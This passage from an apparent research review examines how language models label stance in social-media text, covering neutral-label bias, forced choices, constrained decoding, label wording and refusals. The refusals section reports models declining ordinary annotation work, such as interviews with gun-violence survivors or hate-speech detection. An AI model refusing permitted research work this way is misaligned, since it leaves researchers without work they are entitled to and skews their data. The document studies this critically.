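Model size seems to explain little. Kotte notes that larger models might behave differently, but *Long Live Fine-Tuning* gives some reason to doubt that they would do better. It tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on 900 Reddit comments about false claims, split equally among comments that expressed belief in the claim, corrected it, or did neither ("other"). The larger models were better at recognising comments that took no position, with F1 on "other" rising from 0.19 to 0.50 to 0.55, but worse at recognising belief, where F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.32 to 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.17 on belief,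 half the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The models may have labelled some of the missed believers as correcting the claim instead of as "other", so overuse of the neutral label may not fully explain the low belief scores.

Models of nearly the same size also differ widely in how often they answer outside the allowed labels. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, told models to answer only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST" on P-Stance, where every tweet takes a side. Llama 3 8B gave some other answer for 61 per cent of the tweets, Mistral 7B for 22 per cent and Falcon 7B for 13 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent for GPT-3.5. Llama's figure dropped to 37 per cent on longer posts from a debate website, so the rate also depends on the kind of text.

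A score can also hide abstention. Llama's F1 on P-Stance was 0.711, although it failed to answer 61 per cent of the tweets. That score would be impossible if missing answers counted as misses, so it must cover only the tweets that Llama labelled.

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), a Bengali dataset, gives a cleaner comparison between models, although it measures sentiment instead of stance. People and four models labelled the same 500 social media comments using the same instructions, which said to choose neutral when the sentiment was unclear. The people chose neutral for 316 comments, ChatGPT for 446, Gemini for 460 and Grok for 470, but Claude for only 173. Claude labelled 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for the people.

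Pramanik and colleagues conclude that all the models share a bias towards fallback labels, and that the instructions cause it rather than the individual models. Together, the four models did choose neutral 23 per cent more often than the people did. But Claude, given the same instructions, chose it about half as often as the people. The instruction to fall back on neutral probably did push ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok towards that label, but it can't fully explain how often the models used it.

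One also can't infer much from a model's family. Claude underused the neutral label on the Bengali comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the believers on Reddit.

The topic is harder to rule out as a cause, mainly because nobody has tested it properly. Developers train models to be careful about abortion, so reluctance to label people's views on it would not be surprising. But a US presidential election is just as contentious, and the notable error there was labelling neutral users as supporters. Kotte tested only stance on abortion and suggests repeating the audit on the feminism and atheism tweets from the same benchmark, which would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the models.

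The dataset seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets. Mohammad and colleagues let the annotators who wrote the reference labels infer a stance from indirect evidence, such as the hashtag #chooselife. A model that looks for an explicit statement would label many such tweets neutral. Kotte also asked models for the stance toward "abortion", while the original target was "legalization of abortion", and someone can dislike abortion without wanting to ban it. Some of the 24 to 40 points may therefore reflect models reading the tweets more strictly than the annotators did.

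The other reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model labels 30 per cent of opinionated texts neutral and assigns a side to 30 per cent of neutral texts, so it leans neither way. Of Kotte's 280 tweets, 235 take a side. The model would wrongly label about 70 of these neutral and assign a side to about 14 of the other 45. The neutral share would rise from 16 to 36 per cent, making the model look badly biased towards neutral.

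Koyama and colleagues found that 57 per cent of Reddit posts about data centres took no stance. If we treat their labels as correct, the same model would assign a side to about 137 neutral posts in a similar collection and label about 103 opinionated posts neutral. The neutral share would fall to 53 per cent, and the model would look slightly biased towards finding opinions.

So the share of neutral labels alone is not enough to tell whether a model favours that label. Reporting two rates is more useful: the share of opinionated texts that the model labelled neutral, and the share of neutral texts to which it gave a side. Rostami and colleagues' figures can be read this way, and Kotte's partly can. Equal error rates would not fully explain Kotte's results, since Zephyr mislabelled at least 59 per cent of the opposing tweets, which is high whatever the mix of texts.

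### Whether models use an "unclear" label

Besides neutral texts, the "neutral" label usually has to cover texts that can't be judged. In the evidence so far, models offered a separate label for these texts rarely choose it, and when they do, it is often for the wrong texts.

In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) gave models four classification tasks about software projects, such as deciding whether a code reviewer's comment discusses a possible security defect. The models could answer "unclear" instead of guessing. In two of the tasks, some items also had "unclear" as their reference label, 86 of 648 items overall. The table omits a few items that were too long for a model to read.

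| Model | Truly unclear items labelled "unclear" | Clear items labelled "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 84 | 42 of 554 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2 of 85 | 10 of 560 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 84 | 6 of 557 |

Llama used the label for 9 per cent of all items, but 42 of its 59 uses were on items with a clear answer. Mistral used it for 2 per cent and Claude for 1 per cent, and Claude missed every unclear item. Härtel also tested agents, versions of Claude and Mistral that could search the project's files for more information. They recognised at most one of the 86 unclear items. Härtel suspects that more material makes a model more confident in picking a category.

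These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because some of the reference labels are questionable. In the security task, the models were given the surrounding discussion but the annotators were not. Härtel checked 28 disagreements by hand and decided that the reference label should change in 20 of them. A model with more context was often right not to choose "unclear". In the other task, "unclear" meant that fewer than three quarters of the annotators agreed on a label, which a single reader would not necessarily notice.

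Still, the models almost never used the label even on those lines of code, which matters for stance annotation. A text like "Exactly what Dana said last night" calls for "cannot tell", but if a researcher adds that label to the prompt and the model uses it twice in a thousand texts, this would not show that only two texts were unclear, because the model may have guessed on others.

Models also seem to have trouble distinguishing two kinds of abstention. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) asked models to give sentences one of three labels: ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), not ableist, and unrelated or in need of more context. The models often switched between the last two and gave nearly identical reasons for both. The paper concludes that two labels are enough because the third adds confusion.

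That conclusion is reasonable for ableism, because an unrelated sentence is also not ableist and merging the two loses nothing. In stance detection, however, merging "irrelevant" with "neutral" puts plumber requests in the same category as council notices, and dropping both leaves only favour and against. Researchers who need the distinction could first ask, in a separate step, whether the text is about the target, and then ask for its stance.

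### Refusals

Neutral labels and refusals both lose data, but a refusal contains no information about stance because the model has not judged the text. The researcher then has to decide what to put in the empty cell.

Refusals are now rare for ordinary political text. Li and colleagues had none on ZS-CSD, and only the one already mentioned on VAST. In the Reddit study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 5 of 900 comments on the grounds of its usage policy, and the other models refused none. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* presents these refusals and Sonnet's low score on belief as an effect of safety training, but five refusals are too few to explain a belief score of 0.17. The label's wording may explain more of it, since the prompt asked whether the comment "spreads misinformation". With labels such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the claim about California's water, Sonnet's score on belief rose to 0.72.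 Either a reluctance to accuse someone of spreading misinformation or confusion about what the phrase covers would fit both results.

Models can refuse a large share of requests when the material is distressing. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, and the models refused 44 per cent of requests on average. The usual stated reason was that the descriptions were too graphic, and some refusals were on the grounds that the content promoted or glorified violence, although the speakers were its victims. Explicit language and African American English also triggered refusals, and one racial slur almost always did, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult.

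This is theme coding, not stance coding, but the pattern would carry over to opinion data. If refusals depend on how people speak, the remaining texts no longer represent everyone in the collection.

Refusal rates also differ between models. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of refusals in bias tests, found that all 63 confirmed refusals in one set of replies came from Llama 3.1, and none from Gemma 3 or Mistral. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech in images with text, found few refusals in most models but describes GPT-5 as prone to them. According to the study, sensitive words or pictures can trigger a refusal even when the task is only to detect hate speech, or when the content condemns it.

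Researchers fill the gap in at least four ways, and each has a cost:

- Li and colleagues counted their one refusal as an error, which keeps the text in the total and lowers the model's score.
- *Long Live Fine-Tuning* sent its five refused comments to an older Claude model, which labelled all of them. The results listed under Sonnet 4.6 therefore include a few labels from another model.
- *More Than Sum of Its Parts* left refused items out of its main scores. This is harmless when there are few, but a model that refuses the hardest items will look better than it is.
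- *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hateful memes, counted all 144 of the model's refusals as "hateful", on the assumption that the safety filter reacts to hateful content.

The last choice treats the filter's refusals as labels. This makes some sense for hate speech, although the interviews with gunshot survivors show how often a filter can react to content that is not hateful. It would make no sense for stance, and neither would recording a refusal as neutral, because a refusal doesn't show whether the author is for or against anything.

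To find refusals, *Refusal Is Not Scored* searched replies for typical refusal phrases, and a person then checked every match. All 54 replies that opened with such a phrase were refusals. Of the 13 where the phrase came later, 9 were refusals and 4 were full answers that happened to contain it. Searching only the opening words would have avoided the four errors but missed the nine refusals, so it is worth reading the matches by hand when there are only a few dozen.

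If a model refuses only five of 900 texts, a researcher can label those by hand in a few minutes. When 44 per cent of the labels are missing, the sensible options are a different model or human coders, because the remaining labels describe only the texts that the filter did not block.

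## What models choose when no offered label fits

A label that doesn't fit the text is harder to notice than a refusal, because it looks like any other label, while a refusal leaves a gap in the data. If a model has to label a council notice about a vote on a Main Street car ban as for or against the ban, either label will be wrong, and the researcher will count it as one resident's opinion.

### How a set-up forces a choice

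The mildest way to force a label is to instruct the model to pick one. Li and colleagues told Jev to choose exactly one label for each text. Their list included "neutral", so the instruction caused few problems with texts that took no stance.

Telling a model to answer only from a list of labels does more damage when the list has no neutral option. The instruction makes other answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, which is why some models broke the FAVOR-or-AGAINST rule that Dubreuil and colleagues gave them. Dubreuil and colleagues take GPT-3.5's near-perfect compliance as a sign that the model is decisive and effective. That is fair when every tweet takes a side, but the same behavior would also assign a side to tweets that take none.

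Constrained decoding makes it impossible to disobey. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a listed label to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. For one-word labels, the new probability of a listed label y is

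P_new(y) = P(y) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the listed labels. Every label off the list gets zero.

Suppose a model reads the council notice and gives neutral a probability of 0.90, favour 0.06 and against 0.04. If the list offers only favour and against, Z, their total probability, is 0.10, so favour rises to 0.60 and against to 0.40. Most set-ups then take the most likely label and record the notice as supporting the ban, based on an original difference of two percentage points.

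Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that for a given prompt and output format, this procedure can't lower a model's expected accuracy if the right answer is on the list. Masking divides that answer's probability by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability can't fall. In their tests of open models on mathematics problems and letter puzzles, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. They note that the guarantee fails when the constraint excludes the right answer. If a text takes no stance and the list has only two labels, for and against, the chance of a correct label is zero, however good the model is.

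Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers can make it worse at abstaining, even when the list includes an option to abstain. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen models requests in English and Korean, each with ten software tools to choose from. For 200 of the requests, none of the tools was suitable and the correct answer was "None". Compared with letting the models answer freely, restricting them to the ten names plus "None" lowered accuracy on these requests in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. It did not clearly raise accuracy in any combination.

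Part of this loss comes from cutting the reply short, since a constrained model stops as soon as it has given a label and can't write out its reasoning. Lee separated the two effects by adding a condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20 points, and the restriction recovered 19.5 of them. Most of the recovery came from making answers readable. Across all the models, the restriction corrected 698 wrong answers on these requests, 545 of which had been unreadable before.

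In English, the restriction itself lowered accuracy on these requests. The smallest model got 59 per cent right with one free line and 35.5 per cent under the restriction. Its accuracy on requests that did need a tool rose from 16.5 to 43 per cent, so it had become more likely to name a tool whether or not one was suitable. This is consistent with the proof, which treats the right answer as one exact string. Lee's scoring counts a free reply such as "The answer is None" as correct, but the mask blocks its first word, so the model must begin with "None" or the name of a tool.

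These were very small models choosing tools, and the largest of the three lost only about nine points in English and none in Korean. But stance labelling with a fixed list restricts the model in the same way, so it is worth comparing the neutral shares on a few hundred texts labelled with and without the restriction. Researchers can also let the model reason freely and restrict only the final label.

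Some set-ups compare the probabilities of the labels instead of generating text. Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, had to do this in trial runs with two large models that kept giving long, irrelevant replies. This method tends to penalise longer labels, because a label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models therefore heavily over-predict short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports". Dividing by length introduces a different bias, towards labels whose words often occur together, such as "Business & Finance". In stance work the abstaining label is often the longest, so length would put "neither for nor against" at a large disadvantage to "for".

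### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Researchers have studied missing answers mostly with multiple-choice questions, because they can delete the right option and see what the model does. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) introduced an early example, a test called Know-No. Its easiest part asks about short stories for primary-school children. In one story a boy's family buys him a big cake, and with "a cake" deleted the remaining options are a car, new clothes and a baseball. The table shows the percentage of correct responses. After the deletion, the correct response is to notice that no option fits or, without a hint, to supply the missing answer.

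| Set-up | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the list | 98.7 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Deleted, with "none-of-them" as an option | 80.2 | 49.8 | 96 |
| Deleted, with "none-of-them" in the instructions | 80.4 | 62.2 | 97 |
| Deleted, with no hint | 41.3 | 60.3 | 93 |

The human figures are rough because they come from four people and 100 questions, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to matter. "GPT-4" here means GPT-4o from May 2024, and both models are now old.

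On a harder part of the test, models had to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. GPT-4 scored 69.4 per cent when the right category was on the list and at most 6.2 per cent when it was not. The low score exaggerates the problem, because the other 76 categories probably often included one that nearly fitted, and a person might have chosen it too.

Replacing a wrong option with "none-of-them" barely lowered the strong models' scores when the right answer was still on the list. GPT-4 scored 99.6 per cent on a sample of the story questions and Claude 3 scored 97.6. On a harder task, choosing equations for scientific papers, the same change lowered the score of the much smaller Llama 3 8B from 30.3 to 15.3 per cent.

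Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a similar test on 28 models using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50 per cent when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, but barely changed when it replaced a wrong one. Large models had the problem too, with DeepSeek-V3 dropping from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1 to 60.3.

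The fall was smaller in mathematical reasoning (14.6 per cent) than in business ethics (48.1 per cent), according to the paper's summary. The detailed results give larger figures for both subjects, in the same order. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a maths problem works out the answer before looking for it on the list, so it can detect that the answer is missing, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other, and one will always look best.

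Even in maths, models do not always choose "Something else" when the correct answer is not listed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that reasoned correctly, then recalculated repeatedly to reach one of the listed numbers. It attributes about 29 per cent of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14 per cent of Llama's to misunderstanding the "Something else" option.

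People make similar mistakes. Tam and colleagues cite research on eyewitnesses who identify someone from a line-up when they should identify nobody, and a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was the right answer. That drop of about a third is close to what the strongest models lost. People's scores hardly fell on Know-No, probably because it was easier. A student who is unsure of the material has to guess, but someone who has just read that the family bought a cake knows that the answer is missing.

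Training can reduce the problem, but it can also make a model less accurate when one of the offered answers fits. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "None of the above" option, its accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent when that option was right but fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent when it was wrong. The model had partly learned to choose the option more often.

In all these tests, a model may choose a wrong option simply because it doesn't know the answer. To account for this, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, first asked each question several times with the right answer present, so that they could look separately at the questions a model got right every time. They then deleted the right answer, told the model to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid, and stated that a wrong choice would lose a point while abstaining would lose nothing.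 The last two columns show how often the models chose an invalid option anyway.

| Model and questions | Accuracy with right answer listed | Invalid choices, all questions | Invalid choices, questions always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, maths | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maths | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, maths | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, maths | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
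| GPT-5 mini, maths | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, mixed subjects | 94.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |

The values in the last two columns are close, so missing knowledge explains only a small part of the invalid choices. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option for almost one in five problems it could reliably solve. GPT-5 mini's rate is more than three times as high on mixed subjects as on maths. Kim and Jung do not treat this as a controlled comparison because the two sets differ in size and number of options, but the difference is consistent with the business ethics result.

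Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the rate of invalid choices by less than two percentage points for every model tested. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash made invalid choices on 31 per cent of its solved questions when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 9 per cent when it also warned that there might be no valid option.

More reasoning does not reliably fix this. *AbstentionBench* found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained when they should have 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Some expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. These models were from early 2025. Kim and Jung's models also reasoned before answering, and their error rates were lower but still well above zero.

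### How far this carries over to stance

None of these studies tested this directly for stance by removing "neutral" from a three-label prompt and recording which of the other two labels the neutral texts received. The exam results are a reasonable guide to only some of what would happen in such a test.

Offering only favour and against resembles Know-No without a hint, because both labels are wrong for a no-stance text and the prompt doesn't indicate that the list is incomplete. Judging stance also seems more like business ethics than algebra, because a model can't calculate the answer and then check whether it is listed. It has to pick the label that fits best, and even the council notice is slightly closer to one side than the other. I therefore expect forced labels to be common, and I expect this more strongly for remarks vaguely about the target than for the request for a plumber.

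The analogy with "none of the above" is weaker when neutral is on the list. A model can choose "neutral" as a description of the text without rejecting the other labels, so models that are reluctant to answer "none of the above" may still use "neutral" freely. Pramanik and colleagues also had models sort their 500 Bengali comments by topic. The models put 357 of them under "Other" on average, compared with 291 for the human annotators, and only 11 under "International", compared with 24. The models also identified sarcasm about a quarter as often as people did.

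The exam studies also avoid the kind of question that stance most resembles. Tam and colleagues left out questions whose options form a progression, because deleting one step makes its neighbour a defensible answer, as "an embryo" is when "a fetus" is missing from a list of stages of development. Against, neutral and favour also form a progression, so choosing the neighbouring label for a text that leans slightly one way is a small error. Error rates from exams therefore shouldn't be applied to stance, but the effect of instructions probably does carry over, which is a reason to state in the prompt that some texts take no side.

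### What forced labels do to the count

Forced labels change a published percentage by an amount that depends on how many texts have no stance and how the model labels them. Suppose a share u of the texts in a collection take no side, and a share p of the others favour the target. The model must label each text as favour or against. For simplicity, assume it correctly labels every text that takes a side. It labels a share q of the no-stance texts as favour and the rest as against.

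The favour labels then number (1 − u)Np from the texts with a stance and uNq from the texts without one. Dividing by N gives

measured favour share = (1 − u)p + uq.

The estimated share differs from the true share p by u(q − p), where u is the proportion of texts with no stance and q is the share of those texts that the model gives the label. This error is zero only if every text has a stance or if the model happens to split the no-stance texts in the same proportion as the real opinions. An even split pulls every result towards 50 per cent.

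Suppose 60 per cent of the people with an opinion favour the car ban (p = 0.6) and 40 per cent of the posts take no side (u = 0.4). If the model labels 70 per cent of those posts as favour, measured support is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 64 per cent. If it labels 20 per cent of them as favour, measured support is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44 per cent, so a majority appears as a minority. The table gives measured support for other values, with true support fixed at 60 per cent.

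| Share of posts with no stance | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 | 59 | 61 |
| 40 per cent | 44 | 56 | 64 |
| 60 per cent | 36 | 54 | 66 |

The first column also shows how a false trend can appear. If the ban becomes a news story and the share of posts without a stance rises from 10 to 40 per cent, measured support falls from 56 to 44 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and the model behaves as before.

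A researcher can't determine the size of the error from the model's output alone. If the model labels 64 per cent of posts as support and the researcher also knows that 40 per cent take no side, true support among the remaining posts could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. Narrowing this range requires estimating q by finding some no-stance texts by hand and checking how the model labelled them.

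The formula also works when the list includes neutral, if u is redefined as the share of texts labelled in favour or against that have no stance. When Rostami and colleagues labelled Bluesky users, 19.2 per cent of those with no stance were labelled in favour and 14 per cent against, so q was 0.58. In the Main Street example, these rates would give a measured support of 59.6 per cent, almost exactly the true figure. If the same number of errors had all been in favour, measured support would have been 67 per cent. A neutral label therefore reduces the bias by lowering u, but the bias still depends on how the remaining errors split between favour and against.

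### What decides the side

The wording of a question can determine q even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the prompt is "Does the author support the ban? Answer yes or no." The correct answer for the council notice is no, because its author expresses no support. "No" therefore covers both opponents and people who expressed no view. If the researcher counts every "no" as opposition, q is 0 even with a perfect model, and 60 per cent support is measured as 36 per cent.

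Models can also choose a label using knowledge from outside the text. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines annotation tasks in which the text gives no evidence for an attribute, such as a person's occupation, and the correct label is "cannot determine". A model that recognises the person may answer "actor", which is true but not supported by the text. The three models studied recognised 93 to 99 per cent of the people described, but when the text contradicted what they knew, none of them chose the remembered label in the main set of prompts. Remembered facts are therefore a risk mainly when the text doesn't contradict them.

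When a text expresses no stance, a model may infer one from who wrote it. If a shopkeepers' association posts "See you all at the meeting on Tuesday", the model may label the post as against a ban because shopkeepers often oppose such bans. These guesses may often be right, which would make the overall totals more accurate, but the labels no longer measure what the texts express. A researcher who used them to compare shopkeepers with other residents would partly be measuring the model's assumptions about shopkeepers.

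### Pulls towards particular answers

Some models favour certain answers even when they have no text to label. Aiyappa and colleagues gave FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, their usual stance prompts without the tweet, leaving only the instructions, the question and the target. Whatever the target, the model leaned towards the positive answer, which was "positive", "favor" or "true", depending on the prompt.

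The effect on q depends on how the prompt is phrased. A model that leans towards "favor" labels empty texts as in favour, and so does one that leans towards "true" when the statement to judge is "The statement is in favor of Donald Trump". If the statement is "The statement is against Donald Trump", a lean towards "true" labels them as against, so rephrasing the question can reverse the bias. The two phrasings should be equivalent, but averaged over nine versions of the instructions, the "in favor" version scored 65.5 on the Trump tweets and the "against" version scored 54.5.

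Aiyappa and colleagues looked in the model's training data for the source of its lean towards positive words. Most of these words were more common there than their opposites, which fits the lean. The exception was "favor", which was less common than "against", but the model still leaned towards it. Word counts are therefore at most part of the explanation, and Aiyappa and colleagues do not claim that they cause the lean.

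A standard correction is to divide the probability of each label by its probability when the text is missing. Suppose a model gives favour 0.50 and against 0.40 for a tweet, and favour 0.65 and against 0.25 with no tweet. The ratios are 0.77 for favour and 1.6 for against, so the corrected label is against. The tweet made against more likely, even though favour still had the higher probability.

This correction lowered FlanT5-XXL's scores on the 2016 tweets. One possible reason is that most of those tweets are against their target, so for some prompts the uncorrected bias happened to be towards the most common label. Aiyappa and colleagues acknowledge that this can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell with prompts where the bias was towards "favour". An empty prompt may be a poor substitute for a real text that takes no side. It is still an easy check for bias, because a model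 that is strongly biased towards one label when given no text is unlikely to split the no-stance texts evenly.

A bias towards "yes" or "no" can have several causes, which need different remedies. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million replies. Huang asked each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed that action. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. When it doesn't, the cause could be the word itself, its position in the list of options or the meaning of the answer.

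With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Huang's figures imply −0.49 with "no" printed first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the pull towards the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, measures the pull towards the option printed last.

GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in this test, with a value of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Luna now had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever letter meant agreeing with the proposition. Swapping the order of the options or the letters can't remove this bias, because one option always means agreement.

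The biases were strongest on dilemmas where the model rated the two courses of action nearly equally, and they disappeared where its ratings clearly favored one. Huang's models gave their own moral verdicts instead of labeling other people's texts, so the sizes of the biases don't transfer to stance annotation. But if the pattern holds for stance, the biases would distort labels least on clearly partisan texts and most on texts that give little evidence either way. They would then not show up on a benchmark of clear cases, such as P-Stance.

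Extended reasoning reduced some of these biases, but not reliably. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall bias stayed the same at every level of reasoning effort, though its hidden bias towards agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

The most effective remedy was to drop the answer options. Huang let the models state their decision in their own words and had a second model classify the statement, with "no clear commitment" as one of the categories. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies and never assigned opposite verdicts. Stance annotation could similarly ask the model for a sentence on what the text reveals about the author's position, then classify that sentence in a separate step. The second step would still need a "no position" category, or the classifier would have to assign a stance even when the text reveals none.

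### Dialect and reading difficulty

A bias that depends on how people write distorts comparisons between groups as well as the total. Dubreuil and colleagues looked for such biases in their two-label test. They used a program to identify tweets written in African American English, and sorted posts by difficulty with a standard readability formula based on sentence and word length. Among texts with the same true stance, they then compared how often the models labelled each group correctly.

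Reading difficulty clearly affected the labels on some topics. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in easy posts than in difficult ones, with a gap of up to 40 points for Mistral. GPT-3.5 and Llama were more likely to label difficult posts as opposing gay rights. Most of the models tended to label difficult posts as supporting Barack Obama, but Falcon did the reverse, so the direction of the effect varies between models.

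The evidence on dialect is much thinner. The abstract reports that models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section describes very little bias and reports the association only in FLAN-T5, at a low level. The average gap between the dialects was 4 to 9 points, depending on the model. The comparison uses only 339 tweets in African American English, and because the averages ignore the direction of each gap, random variation alone would make them greater than zero.

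The difficulty results have another possible explanation. Someone who writes a long, formal post against marijuana may also state the position more explicitly than someone who writes a short one, so a model could do better on the formal post without relying on a stereotype. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite a post in simpler or more complex language and see whether the label changes.

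This test uses only texts that take a side, so it doesn't measure how models label texts that don't. If style affects the label even when the text contains a real stance, it probably has more influence when there is none. In the formula, q would then differ between groups. Suppose that in each of two groups of residents, 40 per cent of posts take no stance and 60 per cent of the rest support the ban. If the model labels 70 per cent of one group's no-stance posts as favour and 20 per cent of the other's, the study will report 64 per cent support in one group and 44 per cent in the other. To rule this out, researchers need to check no-stance texts from each group separately, because a pooled check could give a q of 0.45 and hide the difference.

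## How prompt wording and label definitions change the result

Rewriting the prompt can change the labels a model assigns to the same texts. Besides the instructions, target, label options and text, some prompts include examples, background on the topic or the author, or several texts at once.

Published prompts vary greatly in length. Dubreuil and colleagues used a four-sentence prompt. One sentence defined stance as an opinion that a statement expresses or implies, but none defined FAVOR or AGAINST or explained what to do with a tweet that fits neither. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) wrote instructions of 700 to 800 words for each labelling task and applied them to about 305,000 Reddit comments on six crises between the two countries.

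### Label names

Stance datasets name the two sides in different ways, such as favour and against, pro and con, or agree and disagree. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested how much the choice of names matters. They took the label names from nine stance datasets, added synonyms from a lexical database and Claude, and gave three small open models the same prompt with different sets of names. The best and worst sets differed by more than 0.1 in macro-F1 for every model on every dataset, and by more than 0.2 on over half of the datasets.

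| Model and dataset | Worst names | Dataset's own names | Best names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl, SemEval-2016 | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SemEval-2016 | 0.456 | 0.676 | 0.735 |
| Flan-T5-xl, VAST | 0.155 | 0.311 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VAST | 0.175 | 0.237 | 0.409 |

Flan-T5-xl did best on SemEval with the labels "accept", "reject" and "neutral". With "support", "deny" and "neither", it answered "support" almost every time. The best scores are somewhat inflated, because Li, Zhao and Scarton scored every set of labels on the same texts and picked the best set from those results.

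They also developed a way to choose label names without labelled data. It runs 100 unlabelled texts through the model with each candidate set of names, records the activations of the neurons in the last layer, and computes their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high when a few neurons have extreme values, and the method picks the set with the lowest kurtosis. On one dataset of claims, this raised Llama 3's score from 0.55 to 0.77. On the SemEval tweets, it lowered the scores of three of the five models tested.

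The method needs access to a model's internal activations, which commercial providers don't usually offer. The best label names also differed between models, so a pair that worked in one study may not work for another model. With a commercial model, the practical alternative is to try a few sets of names on some hand-labelled texts, then measure the best set's accuracy on others.

Longer label names, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average, although a few scores rose or fell by 0.2 or more. Li, Zhao and Scarton did not test longer names on SemEval or VAST, whose targets are people and topics instead of claims.

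### What the definitions count as a stance

The Reddit study *Long Live Fine-Tuning* compared general and topic-specific labels on its 900 comments about three false claims. The claims were that one couple owns almost all of California's water, that Donald Trump had told people to drink or inject bleach, and that a man's tattoos proved he belonged to a gang. The study covered nine models, seven of them zero-shot. The general labels were "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". For the water claim, the specific labels were outrage, endorse, fact-check, scepticism, meta and off-topic. A fixed mapping converted the specific labels to belief, fact-check and other for scoring. Each cell shows macro-F1 with general labels, then with specific ones.

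| Model | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
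| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.54 |

BART-MNLI, an older model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, gained 0.23 on the water claim and almost nothing on the other two. Four of the seven models did worse on the bleach claim with the specific names. Only Sonnet improved on all three, and its gain on bleach was small enough to be due to chance.

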